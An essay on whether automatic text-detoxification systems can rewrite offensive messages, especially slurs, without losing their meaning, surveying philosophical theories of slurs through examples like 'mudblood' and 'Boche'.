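# Can AI systems remove offensiveness from speech while preserving what was meant?

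## What it would mean to keep the meaning and drop the offence

Text detoxification is the automatic rewriting of an offensive message into an inoffensive one that should keep its content. Computer scientists class it as a kind of style transfer, in which a program changes how a text sounds, such as its formality or politeness, but not what it is about. Detoxification assumes that the offensive part of a message can be separated from the meaningful part. Philosophers and linguists have long debated a similar assumption while trying to explain how a slur differs from the neutral name for the same people.

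*ParaDetox* (Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues, 2022), a collection of message pairs for training rewriting systems, pairs "so why would anyone believe this moron?" with "so why would anyone believe this person?" A paid crowd worker wrote the second version, and programs trained on thousands of such pairs learn to make the same sort of edit. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pejorative Language* points out, "moron" seems both to ascribe low intelligence to someone and to judge him badly for it. Here the low intelligence is the reason for not believing him, and changing "moron" to "person" removes that reason. A reader of the new sentence can't tell whether the writer thought the man stupid, dishonest or badly informed, and might even take the sentence for a sincere question. Another worker offered "somebody like him", which arguably keeps a little of the sneer.

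The builders of these systems differ in how much of the original they promise to keep. *ParaDetox* refers to keeping the "useful content". *MultiParaDetox* (2024), which extends the method to more languages, requires a neutral style, fluency at least equal to the original's, and meaningful content preserved "as much as possible". In *Leveraging Comparable Toxicity Lexicons in Prompt Instructions for Multilingual Text Detoxification*, El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026) want the meaning intact, and give the example of "I don't give a sh*t about your opinion!" becoming "I don't care about your opinion!" A rewrite could meet the "as much as possible" standard and still lose nearly everything, if very little could be kept. The "useful content" standard requires someone to decide which content was useful, and to whom.

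### Offence and derogation

A slur is a word that derogates people for belonging to a group, such as an ethnic, religious or sexual one. A pejorative is any word that conventionally expresses a low opinion, so every slur is a pejorative, but some pejoratives, such as "moron", are not slurs. Many slurs have a neutral counterpart, a non-derogatory word that is supposed to refer to the same people, such as "English" for "Limey" or "German" for the dated "Boche". These distinctions are rough, and *Slurs, Pejoratives, and Hate Speech* (Popa-Wyatt, 2020), a survey of the research, still lists the question of how slurs differ from pejoratives, insults and swear words as an open problem.

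Toxicity is the label that automatic classifiers give to rude, disrespectful or hateful text, and its definition varies between datasets. El Attar and colleagues count a text as toxic if it contains vulgar or profane language, whether or not it targets anyone, so "I f*cking love this movie!!" is toxic. Logacheva and colleagues had their checkers look for "offenses or swear words", which is broader. The difference matters for a message like "obviously feminists cant be good mothers or wives". It contains no vulgar word, so under the narrower definition there is nothing to remove, but Logacheva and colleagues' crowd workers said they could not rewrite it because its content was toxic.

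That sentence would be no kinder with better punctuation and "with respect" at the front, which is why we need to distinguish offence from derogation. Offence is an effect on the state of mind of the people who hear or read something, while derogation is the lowering of the people spoken about. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a slur shouted at a Ku Klux Klan rally, which derogates Black Americans even if nobody present takes offence. The film fan's expletive may offend a prim reader, but it derogates no one.

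A rewrite can easily make the wording less offensive while leaving an offensive claim intact. If a program turns "You can't trust a Boche" into "You can't trust a German", readers will probably find the second sentence milder. But it still means that Germans are untrustworthy, and a German may not see much of an improvement.

### What a sentence means and what a speaker means by it

"Keep the meaning" is also ambiguous. Most later work starts from the philosopher Paul Grice's distinction between what a speaker says and what the speaker means. In an example from *Logic and Conversation* (1975), A asks B how a mutual friend is getting on in his new job at a bank. B replies that he thinks the friend is doing quite well, that he likes his colleagues, and that he hasn't been to prison yet. B says nothing more about prison than that the friend has not been there, but might mean that the friend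 is the type to give in to temptation, or that his colleagues are treacherous. Grice tied "saying" closely to the conventional meaning of the words, and coined the term "implicature" for what a speaker gets across without saying it.

On Grice's account, what a speaker means depends on what the speaker intends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) illustrates this with a driver who flashes her headlights at an oncoming car at night. She intends the other driver to believe that his lights are off. She also intends him to recognise that she intends this, and to treat that recognition as part of his reason for believing it. Together, these three intentions make the flash mean "your lights are off". A rewriting program has only the words of a message, and perhaps the surrounding thread, so it has to infer the speaker's intentions, as any stranger would.

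Four kinds of content come up again and again in the study of slurs, and an editor can damage each of them separately.

Truth-conditional content is the part of a sentence's meaning that determines whether the sentence is true or false. "The hotel is cheap and clean" is true if the hotel is both and false otherwise.

A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted. Rothschild's *Presupposition* opens with the example "John stopped smoking", which takes for granted that John used to smoke. So does "John didn't stop smoking", at least in ordinary conversation. Linguists call this kind of survival projection. The offence in a slur projects unusually strongly. "He isn't a Boche" denies that one man is German but still insults Germans. The offence in an ordinary insult often doesn't project. Someone who says that Steve is not a bastard need not have disparaged Steve or anyone else.

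A conventional implicature is something a word conveys by convention without affecting whether the sentence is true. "The hotel is cheap but clean" is true in the same circumstances as the version with "and", though "but" also suggests that cleanliness is surprising at that price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* reports an objection to this category from the philosopher Kent Bach, who holds that someone who calls Jill "English and therefore brave" has said more than someone who calls her "English and brave". On Grice's view, the first speaker only implies that Jill's bravery follows from her being English. An editor who replaces "therefore" with "and" has therefore changed what the speaker said if Bach is right, but only what the speaker implied if Grice is.

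A conversational implicature depends on the context. Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party and she answers, "I have to work." Her words don't literally mean no, but Alan will take them as a no because he assumes that she is answering his question. Barb can cancel the implicature by adding "but I'll come along afterwards". She couldn't cancel what "but" or "therefore" suggests in the same way, because that suggestion is part of the word's conventional meaning.

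Grice observed that when a conversational implicature depends only on what the speaker said, any other way of saying the same thing will normally carry it too. Barb could say "I'm on shift that evening" and still turn Alan down. The exceptions are implicatures that arise from the manner of speaking. In Grice's example, a reviewer writes that Miss X produced a series of sounds corresponding closely to the score of "Home sweet home", instead of writing that she sang it, and readers gather that the singing was dreadful. A paraphrase that used "sang" would still report the performance but would lose the criticism. So a rewriter can change Barb's wording freely but has to be very careful with the reviewer's.

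### Claim, attitude and act

For judging a rewrite, it helps to use a coarser division into claim, attitude and act. The claim is what the speaker asserted, the attitude is the feeling or stance that comes across, and the act is what the speaker does in speaking, such as insulting, warning, protesting or teasing. The division isn't perfectly clean. B's hint about the friend at the bank is probably best treated as a second, unspoken claim, and it is disputed whether the contempt in a slur belongs with the claim or the attitude.

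The act is the easiest of these to overlook. In another of Grice's examples, someone at a genteel tea party calls Mrs X "an old bag". After an appalled silence, another guest says how delightful the weather has been. The guest is responding to what the speaker has just done, not disputing anything about Mrs X. If the speaker had said that Mrs X can be tiresome, the others might have gone on chatting.

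One of the programs that Logacheva and colleagues trained turned "f*ck you, i wont do what you tell me" into "I won't do what you tell me." The rewrite keeps the refusal and removes the insult. But the original is almost word for word a line from a 1992 protest song by Rage Against the Machine, so whoever typed it may have been quoting the song rather than refusing or insulting anyone.

A rewrite may preserve only the claim, both the claim and the attitude, or all three. Detoxification is coherent at any of these levels if some inoffensive sentence preserves everything at that level.

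Even when the language has a polite sentence with the same meaning, a particular program can fail to find it. Given the complaint that the economies of Venezuela, Iraq and others were "still sh*t", one early system in the *ParaDetox* comparison wrote that they were "still intact". This was clearly an error, since another system wrote "still bad", which is polite and roughly faithful. Better engineering can fix such mistakes, but it can't help where no suitable sentence exists.

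The condition also depends on the word "inoffensive", which means little until someone decides whose offence counts. A sentence can pass as inoffensive and still derogate people, as the one about trusting Germans does.

The answer can differ for the writer's claim, attitude and act. In one example of an expletive used for emphasis, listed by El Attar and colleagues, the language model GPT-4.1-mini changed "dmvs are un f*cking believable" to "dmvs are unbelievable." (DMVs are the American offices that issue driving licences.) Detoxification looks coherent here for the claim, which survives, and probably for the attitude. The exasperation is weaker, but inoffensive wording such as "absolutely unbelievable, every single time" can strengthen it again. Whether the act survives depends on how finely one describes it. The new sentence still complains, but if the act includes swearing in public,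 as a small deliberate breach of manners, a polite sentence cannot perform it.

In the Harry Potter novels, "mudblood" is a slur for witches and wizards whose parents have no magic. The neutral term is "muggle-born". An AI system could therefore rewrite "The new teacher is a mudblood" as "The new teacher is muggle-born".

Philosophers disagree about whether even the claim survives when a neutral word replaces a slur. In Popa-Wyatt's survey, some hold that the two words make the same contribution to a sentence's truth, while others hold that the slur adds something false about the people it targets. The attitude is certainly lost. One could try to restore it by writing, "The new teacher is muggle-born, and I look down on her for it," but the speaker is now reporting his contempt, which a listener can question. Most muggle-borns would probably still find the longer sentence offensive.

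The act is even harder to preserve. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who calls another person a "loser" is soliciting listeners to see that person as inferior, and someone who uses a slur plausibly does the same for a whole group. A sentence that did this without being offensive would be odd. An expletive and a slur can therefore differ at every level, even though a toxicity classifier may flag both with equal confidence.

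### Why "mudblood" and "Boche"

Printing a slur in current use, even as an example, has some of the same effects as using it. Overhearing one can make an unprejudiced listener feel complicit. "Mudblood", from the Harry Potter novels, avoids this problem, and no reader belongs to the group it targets. The novels also supply the ideology of pure blood behind the contempt and a neutral counterpart, "Muggle-born".

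It is convenient that "mudblood" doesn't wound the person reading it, but this also limits the example. Readers can probably judge what the word conveys inside the story, but they learn how much it hurts second-hand, from the characters. Because the word is made up, with no real victims and no real taboo around it, it is also a poor test of any theory that attributes the offence of slurs to their history or to the prohibition on saying them. It may make the rival theories look stronger than they are, since the word carries little besides conventional contempt.

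"Boche" has part of what the other word lacks, because real people used it against real people through two world wars. But slurs differ in force, and their force changes over time. This one has faded so far that many English speakers will have met it only in old books and films. Neither word can show what it is like to be the target of a slur in current use. An argument that depends on that experience needs a current slur as its example, and an abbreviated form is usually enough to identify it.

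## Theories that make the insult part of what the word means

Suppose that Draco Malfoy, a bully in the Harry Potter novels, writes "Hermione is a mudblood", and a program changes this to "Hermione is muggle-born". The new sentence is true, since Hermione's parents have no magic. Whether it still says what Draco wrote depends on whether the insult was part of the content of his sentence. Many philosophers hold content theories, which explain the offence of a slur by something that the word means or conveys. They disagree about what sort of content this is, and so about what the program has removed.

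### A false description

On the most direct view, "mudblood" describes Hermione, much as "left-handed" would, except that the description is vile and untrue. Hom (2025) defends a theory of this kind in *Inflammatory Content*, having first published it in 2008. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the original theory holds that applying a slur to someone means saying they ought to suffer certain harmful treatment for having certain bad qualities, all because they belong to the group. For one slur against Chinese people, the treatment includes higher college admissions standards and exclusion from managerial jobs, and the qualities include deviousness. If we fill in details from the novels, Draco's sentence would mean roughly that Hermione ought to lose her wand and her place at school for stealing her magic, all because she is muggle-born.

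Draco need not have any of this in mind. Hom is an externalist about meaning: he thinks the meaning of a word depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. People who know nothing about the biology of elms can still talk about elms, because their community's practices connect the word to the right trees. Hom thinks a racist ideology and the discrimination that goes with it fix the meaning of a slur. On this view, a child who picks up "mudblood" at school expresses its full derogatory meaning without knowing it.

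Hom and Robert May further argued that nobody deserves a low opinion or bad treatment merely for belonging to a group, so nobody has the property that a slur ascribes. The slur therefore applies to nobody, as "unicorn" applies to nothing. On this view, the belief that muggle-borns are mudbloods is false, like the belief that white horses are unicorns, although the belief that mudbloods are mudbloods is trivially true, like the belief that unicorns are unicorns. The argument needs the "ought" in the formula to be a genuine moral ought. If it meant only what the pure-blood rules demand, Hermione would fit the description.

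If Hom and May are right, the program has turned a false sentence into a true one. A friend might defend Hermione by saying "Hermione is not a mudblood", which is true on Hom and May's view. The program would change this to "Hermione is not muggle-born", which is false and makes her parentage sound like an accusation.

Neufeld (2019), in *An Essentialist Theory of the Meaning of Slurs*, also concludes that slurs apply to no one, but she argues from psychology. She compares slurs to words for natural kinds, such as "water" and "tiger". People use "water" for whatever underlying stuff makes samples of it clear, drinkable and liable to freeze, even if they don't know what that stuff is. On her account, people who use a slur are likewise trying to refer to an inner nature that members of a group share and that causes their supposed bad qualities. "Hermione is a mudblood" would then mean that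 she has the mudblood nature and that it disposes her to be, say, sly or bad at magic. No such nature exists, so the sentence is false, even if Hermione happens to be sly for some other reason.

Neufeld's opening example is a tweet that the Cologne police sent on New Year's Eve 2016. They wrote that they were checking hundreds of people at the main station, using a police abbreviation for North Africans. After a public outcry, the police chief said that people from the region committed a lot of crime and that the force had needed an internal term for this. Neufeld thinks the police had in effect coined a slur, a word that attributed crime to something in the nature of North Africans. A tweet about "hundreds of North Africans" would have reported who was at the station without making that attribution.

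Neufeld also has some linguistic evidence. A schoolboy says of a classmate who dislikes sport and likes art, "John is not gay, but he is still a f—." The sentence is nasty but not contradictory, and other pupils will understand it. Replacing the slur with the neutral word gives "John is not gay, but he is still gay." If the two words were true of exactly the same people, the original should sound just as absurd. Several philosophers reply that the boy isn't using the slur literally, though Neufeld complains that none of them has argued for this. Whoever is right, a program that simply replaces slurs with neutral words will produce nonsense here.

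The weakness of both theories is that bigots seem to get some facts right. If Draco called Ron Weasley a mudblood, he would be mistaken as well as rude, because Ron comes from an old wizarding family. He doesn't make that mistake when he says it of Hermione, who is muggle-born. Hom can explain the difference because his formula includes "muggle-born". Neufeld leaves the neutral word's meaning out of her account entirely, so she would have to say that, in Ron's case, Draco was attributing the imaginary essence to someone who isn't usually thought to have it.

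Removing the slur removes the attitude and the act of derogation along with the claim. For Hom, derogating someone means applying the slur's content to them, so the derogation disappears with the content. He adds that people who use a slur signal their approval of sorting the world in that way, which is how he explains the offence that remains in "Hermione is not a mudblood". This signal also disappears with the slur. Anyone who wanted to restore the original meaning would have to write out the formula in full, which no sensible moderator would allow.

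### What James Baldwin denied

In a 1963 interview with Kenneth Clark, the writer James Baldwin said, "I am not a n*, I am a man!" He added that anyone who thought he was one must need him to be, and that white people had invented this figure and would have to find out why.

Hom argues from the premise that Baldwin was telling the truth when he denied that the slur applied to him. Under what Hom calls the identity thesis, the slur and the word "Black" are true of exactly the same people. Baldwin was Black, so his denial would be false, and one of the most perceptive writers on race in America would have been confused about his own race. The neutral rewrite, "I am not Black, I am a man," denies Baldwin's race instead of the racist belief he was rejecting, and it suggests that a person can't be both Black and a man.

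Hom has another objection to the identity thesis. If "mudblood" and "muggle-born" mean the same thing, then "all muggle-borns are mudbloods" is as certain as "all muggle-borns are muggle-born". A pure-blood fanatic who said the first sentence would be stating a necessary truth, and Hermione's friends would be wrong to deny it.

Defenders of the identity thesis can say that Baldwin was objecting to a word, much as someone who says "I'm not cold, I'm freezing" is cold but thinks "cold" is too weak. Linguists call this metalinguistic negation, and it is a fairly plausible reading of Baldwin's denial taken by itself. It works less well for what he said next. "If you think I'm a n*, it means you need him" would have to mean something like "if you think the N-word properly applies to me, it means you need the N-word". Baldwin was talking about a person whom white people had made up, which is hard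 to read as a remark about vocabulary. This second sentence is probably better evidence for Hom than the famous denial. Someone could still hold that Baldwin was giving the word a special sense to make his point, in which case the sentence would be weak evidence of what the word meant when a racist used it.

This disagreement hardly matters for a rewriting program, though, because substituting the neutral word fails either way. If Baldwin was denying a racist belief, the neutral word reverses his meaning, and if he was rejecting a word, the program has removed the word he was rejecting. A human editor might try "I am not the inferior creature you have imagined, I am a man." If Hom is right about what Baldwin was claiming, that keeps the claim and some of the anger. But Baldwin was throwing back a word that white Americans had used on people like him, and the edited sentence no longer does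 that.

### The same claim with an insult attached

Many philosophers instead say that Draco's sentence is true. Allan Gibbard, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought that non-racists can recognise some of what racists say as "truths objectionably couched". On this view, "Hermione is a mudblood" is true because she is muggle-born, and the insult is not in the part of the meaning that determines whether the sentence is true.

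The idea goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege, who observed that "dog" and "cur" pick out the same animals although "cur" has a nasty colouring. Frege thought colouring was subjective and depended on what each hearer felt. The philosopher Michael Dummett objected that meaning is what speakers convey to one another, so it can't be private. Williamson (2003), in *Inference, Reference and the Semantics of Pejoratives*, keeps Frege's distinction between what a word picks out and its colouring, but makes the colouring public by treating it as a conventional implicature, like the contrast in "cheap but clean". "Franz was a Boche" is true exactly when Franz was German, but by convention it also implies that he was cruel and despicable because he was German.

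Because the implication comes from convention, the speaker's private feelings can't remove it. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man who uses a slur for Italians to say that he loves them and that they are his favourite people on earth still insults them. This view also explains why "Hermione is not a mudblood" offends, since the denial applies only to the claim about her parentage.

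On Williamson's account, replacing "mudblood" with "muggle-born" would leave the claim untouched and remove the implication that Hermione is despicable for her birth. This changes more than the tone, because the implication is a false proposition that readers of the original could have disputed and readers of the rewrite never see. One difficulty for the account is that slurs can make people who overhear them feel like accomplices, while "but" usually doesn't. Someone who overhears "poor but honest" and sees no contrast between the two may just be irritated.

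The linguist Philippe Schlenker proposed in 2007 that a slur triggers a presupposition. As Jeshion (2025) describes his view in *Slurs, Inflammatory Language, and the Specificity Problem*, when Draco uses a slur for Hermione, he asserts that she is muggle-born and takes for granted that he believes muggle-borns are despicable. Others, including Bianca Cepollaro and Isidora Stojanovic, have also explained slurs by presupposition.

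On this theory, a slur can also change what the people in a conversation take for granted. Speakers and listeners share assumptions, and they often add new ones without comment. If someone says "Avery broke the copy machine" to colleagues who didn't know it was broken, they will normally just accept that it is. Similarly, if someone asks "Was there a mudblood on the train today?" and the others answer yes or no without protest, contempt for muggle-borns becomes one of the group's shared assumptions. Replacing "mudblood" with "muggle-born" keeps the question about the passengers, but the speaker no longer expresses contempt or draws the listeners into it.

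Presuppositions are easier to cancel than the insult in a slur, however. A person can say "Frank believes that John stopped smoking, but John has never smoked" without being committed to the claim that John once smoked. Lepore (2024), in *Inflammatory Language*, tries the same test with a slur. Someone reports that Draco called Hermione a mudblood, repeating the word, and adds that she herself doesn't look down on anyone for being muggle-born. If the insult were a presupposition, the addition should cancel it, but it doesn't. Another philosopher, Mark Richard, points out that a driver who yells an insult at someone who has cut him off is hardly entitled to assume that his passenger agrees. He can insult the other driver without that agreement. Lepore and his co-author Una Stojnić think that every content theory fails, and locate the offence in the sound or spelling of slurs.

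### Contempt that the speaker shows

"Ouch" expresses pain without describing it, and a slur may express contempt in the same way, without stating any proposition about its target. The linguist Christopher Potts developed a theory of this kind for expressives, words like "damn" and "bastard" that express a feeling. He classed what they convey as conventional implicature too, but modelled it with numbers.

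Potts writes an expressive index as ⟨a I b⟩, where *a* and *b* are individuals and I is an interval within [−1, 1] that represents how *a* feels about *b*. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, [−1, 1] means that *a* is more or less indifferent to *b*, [0.8, 1] is very warm, and [−0.5, 0] is negative. A narrower interval means a more intense feeling. A pejorative changes the index. If Bill is indifferent to George and then calls him by a slur, ⟨Bill [−1, 1] George⟩ might become ⟨Bill [−0.5, 0] George⟩. Likewise, when Draco writes "mudblood", his interval for Hermione narrows and moves down. "Muggle-born" contributes the same thing to the sentence's truth but leaves the interval unchanged.

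Potts also holds that expressives resist paraphrase, because people are never quite satisfied with a description of the feeling as a substitute for the word. "That damn dog is barking again" could become "The dog is barking again, and I feel annoyed with it." The paraphrase is accurate but unsatisfying, because it reports the annoyance that "damn" expresses directly. In 2001 the philosopher Jennifer Hornsby suggested something similar about slurs. She wrote that using a slur is as if the speaker had said the neutral word while making a certain gesture, and that no proposition captures what the gesture conveys. She left it unclear how literally to take the gesture.

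Potts's point about paraphrase concerns replacing an expressive with a description, so it leaves open replacing one expressive with a milder one. "That blasted dog is barking again" is milder than the original and still expresses the annoyance. This may be why ordinary swearing is often easy to clean up. The same method doesn't work for a slur, because a more polite-sounding word that expressed the same contempt for muggle-borns would be another slur.

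An editor could also preserve the strength of the feeling but change what it is about. "Here comes that insufferable Hermione" might lower Draco's interval for her as far as "mudblood" did, without any slur, but he would now be complaining about her character rather than her birth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related objection to Potts, that Bill could lower the index just by saying "Here comes George!" in a contemptuous voice. The numbers can't represent what is distinctively racist about a slur.

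Jeshion is more specific about the feeling. In her theory, identity expressivism, a slur refers to the same group as its neutral counterpart, expresses contempt for the members because they belong to it, and identifies them by that membership, as though being muggle-born were the main fact about what Hermione is as a person. Only the reference to the group affects whether a sentence is true. Draco's sentence is therefore roughly equivalent to "Hermione is a muggle-born" said with a sneer. The program's written version has no sneer, so it loses both the contempt and the idea that her birth defines her, although readers who know Draco may infer them anyway.

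On Jeshion's view, Draco has not asserted that Hermione deserves contempt. She draws on research in psychology and moral philosophy to argue that contempt is a way of regarding someone as lesser. It has no particular feel, it can coexist with real appreciation of the person's good points, and people can have it without knowing it. A genial old pure-blood might call muggle-borns mudbloods, enjoy their company and sincerely deny that he finds them despicable. A rewrite that added "and I find such people despicable" would attribute to him a belief he doesn't hold.

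Jeshion gives an example in which a speaker expresses this contempt without causing offence. Two homophobic friends are alone with a man they believe to be gay, who barely understands English. One of them tells him that he is a f—. The man has never heard the word, and he will never meet anyone else who has associations with it. Nobody takes offence and nobody ever will, but Jeshion thinks it obvious that the speaker has derogated him. If she is right, using a neutral word instead would have made a moral difference, even though a survey of everyone's reactions would have found no improvement.

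The philosopher Elisabeth Camp thinks that someone who uses a slur both says that a person belongs to a group and endorses a derogating perspective on the group, which is broader than a feeling. A perspective, in a definition that Neufeld quotes, is "a disposition to notice, explain, and respond to some part of the world" in certain ways. A wizard with the pure-blood perspective might suspect cheating if he heard that the muggle-born Hermione came top in an exam, and would blame her blood if she came bottom. He may never have formed a general belief about muggle-borns, and we could not predict his reaction to the next piece of news from a list of such beliefs.

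Camp's theory does the most to explain why slurs make decent listeners feel complicit. She argues that anyone who understands a slur briefly thinks of the group in the way it suggests, whether they want to or not. They also remember that the word exists because plenty of people around them think that way. On her account, changing "mudblood" to "muggle-born" keeps the statement about Hermione's birth, removes the endorsement of that way of thinking and spares the listener from briefly sharing it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that signalling a perspective isn't usually enough to make others feel complicit. A "Ron Paul" bumper sticker signals the driver's libertarian views, but people in the car behind don't feel complicit in them. Camp needs to explain why hearing a slur is so different from reading a sticker.

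### What a slur allows people to conclude

Dummett, and after him the American philosopher Robert Brandom, explained slurs by the reasoning they permit. They are inferentialists, who hold that the meaning of a word consists in the inferences that people in a community may make with it. "Boche" has a rule for bringing it into a conversation and a rule for what follows once it is there:

- x is German, therefore x is a Boche.
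- x is a Boche, therefore x is cruel.

Someone who accepts both rules can infer "Franz is cruel" from "Franz is German". Logicians call adding such a word to a language a non-conservative extension, because it lets speakers draw conclusions in their old vocabulary that they couldn't draw before. The rules for "mudblood" would let speakers infer "mudblood" from "muggle-born", and something like "unfit to do magic" from "mudblood".

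A pure-blood fanatic could justify either Draco's sentence or the program's version with the same facts about Hermione's parents, but different conclusions follow from each. Inferentialists count those conclusions as part of a sentence's meaning, so for them the substitution changes the claim.

Muehlebach (2021), in *Neopragmatist Inferentialism and Derogatory Terms*, defends this approach using Brandom's picture of conversation as a game in which players keep score of one another's commitments. By calling Hermione a mudblood, Draco commits himself to her being unfit for magic and has to give reasons if someone challenges him. He also licenses his listeners to repeat what he said, draw the conclusion, and act on it. Actions are also moves in the game, so cordially hugging someone just after calling her a Boche clashes with the word as much as calling her a lovely person would. Substituting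 a neutral word therefore cancels Draco's commitment and withdraws the licence he gave others. Inferentialists need no separate category for his contempt, since it consists largely in what he is prepared to conclude about muggle-borns and do to them.

But some readers may still be able to reach the conclusion. Draco's friends accept both rules, so when they read "Hermione is muggle-born" they can infer "mudblood" and then "unfit" by themselves. They would be responsible for that inference, since Draco would not have vouched for it. Readers who reject the rules can't make the inference, so the effect of the same edit can vary greatly between communities. Muehlebach suggests that French people who had just lived through the First World War would probably have accepted the inference from "German" to "likely to be cruel", which French people today would not. A Paris newspaper editor who changed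 "Boche" to "German" in 1919 might not have stopped many readers from making that inference.

Williamson objected to Dummett's account that people who would never make these inferences still understand "Boche", and are offended because they understand it. Whiting (2008), in *Conservatives and racists*, examines attempts by Paul Boghossian and Brandom to deal with the problem. Muehlebach answers that understanding a word means knowing which inferences the community treats as correct, while using it means endorsing them. Another objection to her view is that few speakers could list everything a slur commits them to, and she replies that understanding comes in degrees. Both answers seem reasonable, but they leave a rewriter with an awkward job, because on this view a historian may know better than the speaker what the speaker's sentence meant.

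### Writing the contempt out

If Hom, Neufeld or the inferentialists are right, the neutral word changes what Draco claimed. If Williamson, Schlenker, Potts, Jeshion or Camp is right, the claim can survive, but the program has removed something else that Draco conveyed. The natural repair is to state the missing part in plain words, as in "Hermione is muggle-born, and I despise such people."

None of the last five theorists would accept the repaired sentence as an exact equivalent. Williamson and Schlenker would point out that Draco now openly asserts what he had previously conveyed without asserting. Potts and Jeshion would say that he is describing a feeling he used to express, and Camp would say that he has stated only part of a perspective. These differences are fairly fine, and the repaired sentence might do for many practical purposes. But the insult remains, as it did in the earlier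 example of the muggle-born teacher. It even imitates projection, since "Hermione is not muggle-born, and I despise such people" insults them too.

Under these theories, better wording can't remove the insult and keep everything the slur meant. On Jeshion's account, expressing contempt for people because of the group they belong to already treats them as lesser, so a sentence can't express that contempt faithfully without derogating them. The other four theories propose different mechanisms, but on each of them a sentence can keep what the slur added only by conveying something degrading about muggle-borns.

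An outsider can also describe the speaker's attitude without adopting it, as in "Draco, who looks down on muggle-borns, says that Hermione is one." Hermione could probably read that calmly. But it is no longer Draco's message, so a service that posts rewritten messages in the first person under the sender's name can't use this form.

### Whether only the claim matters

Someone who builds detoxification systems might answer that the program only needs to keep the information about Hermione and can drop Draco's contempt. This is close to the promise in *ParaDetox* to keep the "useful content". This answer assumes that Hom, Neufeld and the inferentialists are wrong, because on their theories the statement about Hermione's birth is only part of what Draco claimed.

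One way to test the answer is to use the rewrite as a report. Draco writes "Hermione is a mudblood", and someone tells a teacher, "Draco said that Hermione is muggle-born." Hom, borrowing a test from Kent Bach, judged that reports like this misrepresent the speaker, and concluded that the insult must be part of what the speaker said. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this doesn't make the insult part of the word's literal meaning, since "what is said" can include material from the context. But even if Hom's conclusion is too strong, the teacher has reason to complain if she relied on the report to decide whether Draco and Hermione should work together, because it left out what she most needed to know. The report would be adequate for someone who only wanted to know about Hermione's parents.

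Sentences that attack the prejudice are a harder test. Lepore imagines a recovering bigot who says, "Our entire way of thinking about mudbloods is wrong!" Replacing the slur with "muggle-borns" keeps the point and probably improves the sentence. But the program would turn "A school that treats muggle-borns as mudbloods is unjust", which follows the pattern of one of Hom's examples, into "A school that treats muggle-borns as muggle-borns is unjust", which objects to treating people as what they are. Similarly, "There are no mudbloods", said by someone who rejects the whole idea, becomes "There are no muggle-borns", which is false and rather sinister.

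Philosophers who think that the slur and the neutral word apply to the same people have to treat such sentences as remarks about the word. "There are no mudbloods" would mean that "mudblood" is not the right thing to call anyone. This reading is tolerable and suggests a decent edit, "Nobody deserves contempt for being muggle-born." The same approach fits the sentence about the school less well. As Hom says of his own version of that sentence, the complaint is mainly about how the institution treats people and only secondarily about what it calls them.

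So keeping only the claim is reasonable when the slur mainly identifies someone. If Draco writes "The mudblood left her book on the train", whoever finds the book needs to know only that it belongs to Hermione. But keeping only the claim badly distorts the meaning when the speaker uses the word to reject the contempt behind it, as Baldwin did. A program that replaces each slur on a list with its neutral counterpart will treat both uses the same way.

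## Theories that place the offence in the choice, the taboo or the sound of the word

Some philosophers disagree with content theorists and think that a slur's offence comes from something other than its content. "Mudblood" may mean no more than "muggle-born", and the offence may come from the speaker's choice of the ruder word, the prohibition on saying it, the thoughts it brings to mind, or even its spelling and sound. If so, a program that changes "Hermione is a mudblood" to "Hermione is muggle-born" can leave the claim unchanged, though it may still lose something Draco was trying to get across.

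### Choosing the ruder word

A man who calls his mother "my old lady" instead of "my mother" is talking about the same woman, but he sounds less respectful. Bolinger, in *The Pragmatics of Slurs*, thinks that slurs offend in much the same way. Suppose a community has two expressions for a group, and everyone knows that only one of them goes with a certain attitude. If a speaker knows this and is free to use either, choosing that expression signals that he shares the attitude, whether or not he means to signal it.

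Choosing a word can signal an attitude that isn't part of the word's meaning. Bolinger's example is "cisgendered", which means not transgender. She observes that hardly anyone but trans people and their allies uses the word, so a speaker who chooses it seems to sympathise with them. A dictionary definition would not include that sympathy.

On this account, Draco's sentence conveys contempt because he could have written "muggle-born" and didn't. "Hermione is not a mudblood" also conveys contempt, because the speaker still chose the slur and is disputing only Hermione's parentage. If a teacher asks a witness for Draco's exact words, the witness has no such choice, so repeating the slur reveals nothing about her own attitude. Someone who doesn't know the word is a slur doesn't convey contempt by using it either, though Bolinger thinks listeners can reasonably take offence, because they usually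 can't tell that he doesn't know.

The account also explains why slurs for the same group differ in force. People associate some with mild disdain and others with a wish to do harm, and some are more reliable signs of the speaker's attitude. "Boche" has weakened because people stopped using it, so nothing reinforced the association.

Nunberg (2016), in *The Social Life of Slurs*, puts more emphasis on which group uses the word. In one of his examples, a university dean says that junior scholars who neglect research "ain't gonna get tenure". "Aren't going to" would have made the same claim, but by saying "ain't gonna" the dean suggests that anyone with common sense can see it. In what Nunberg calls ventriloquism, a speaker replaces the word that people in the conversation would normally use with another group's word, to side with that group's point of view. Someone who says "Boche" is likewise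 speaking as one of the people who dislike Germans.

Nunberg doubts that each slur has a fixed attitude attached to it. In the 1960s, white hippies had a slang word for Black people that the novelist Ken Kesey called a "term of endearment" but many Black people found condescending. According to Nunberg, both sides understood that the word expressed an idea of Black life that helped the hippies think of themselves as outsiders, but they disagreed about whether that idea was fair. A program that tried to preserve the attitude would have to classify it as warm or patronising. A neutral word would convey neither attitude, and would also hide that the speaker was a hippie.

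Choice theories also have critics. Nunberg himself objects that "asshole" is insulting although English has no neutral synonym for it, so the availability of a politer word can't fully explain the offence. Falbo, in *Slurs, Neutral Counterparts, and What You Could Have Said*, argues that both he and Bolinger overstate the role of neutral counterparts.

If Bolinger or Nunberg is right, replacing "mudblood" with "muggle-born" keeps what Draco claimed about Hermione but deletes a signal he chose to send. It may also send a new one, because the message doesn't show that a program changed the word. Readers who think Draco chose "muggle-born" himself will take him for someone who avoids slurs, or at least knows when to avoid them.

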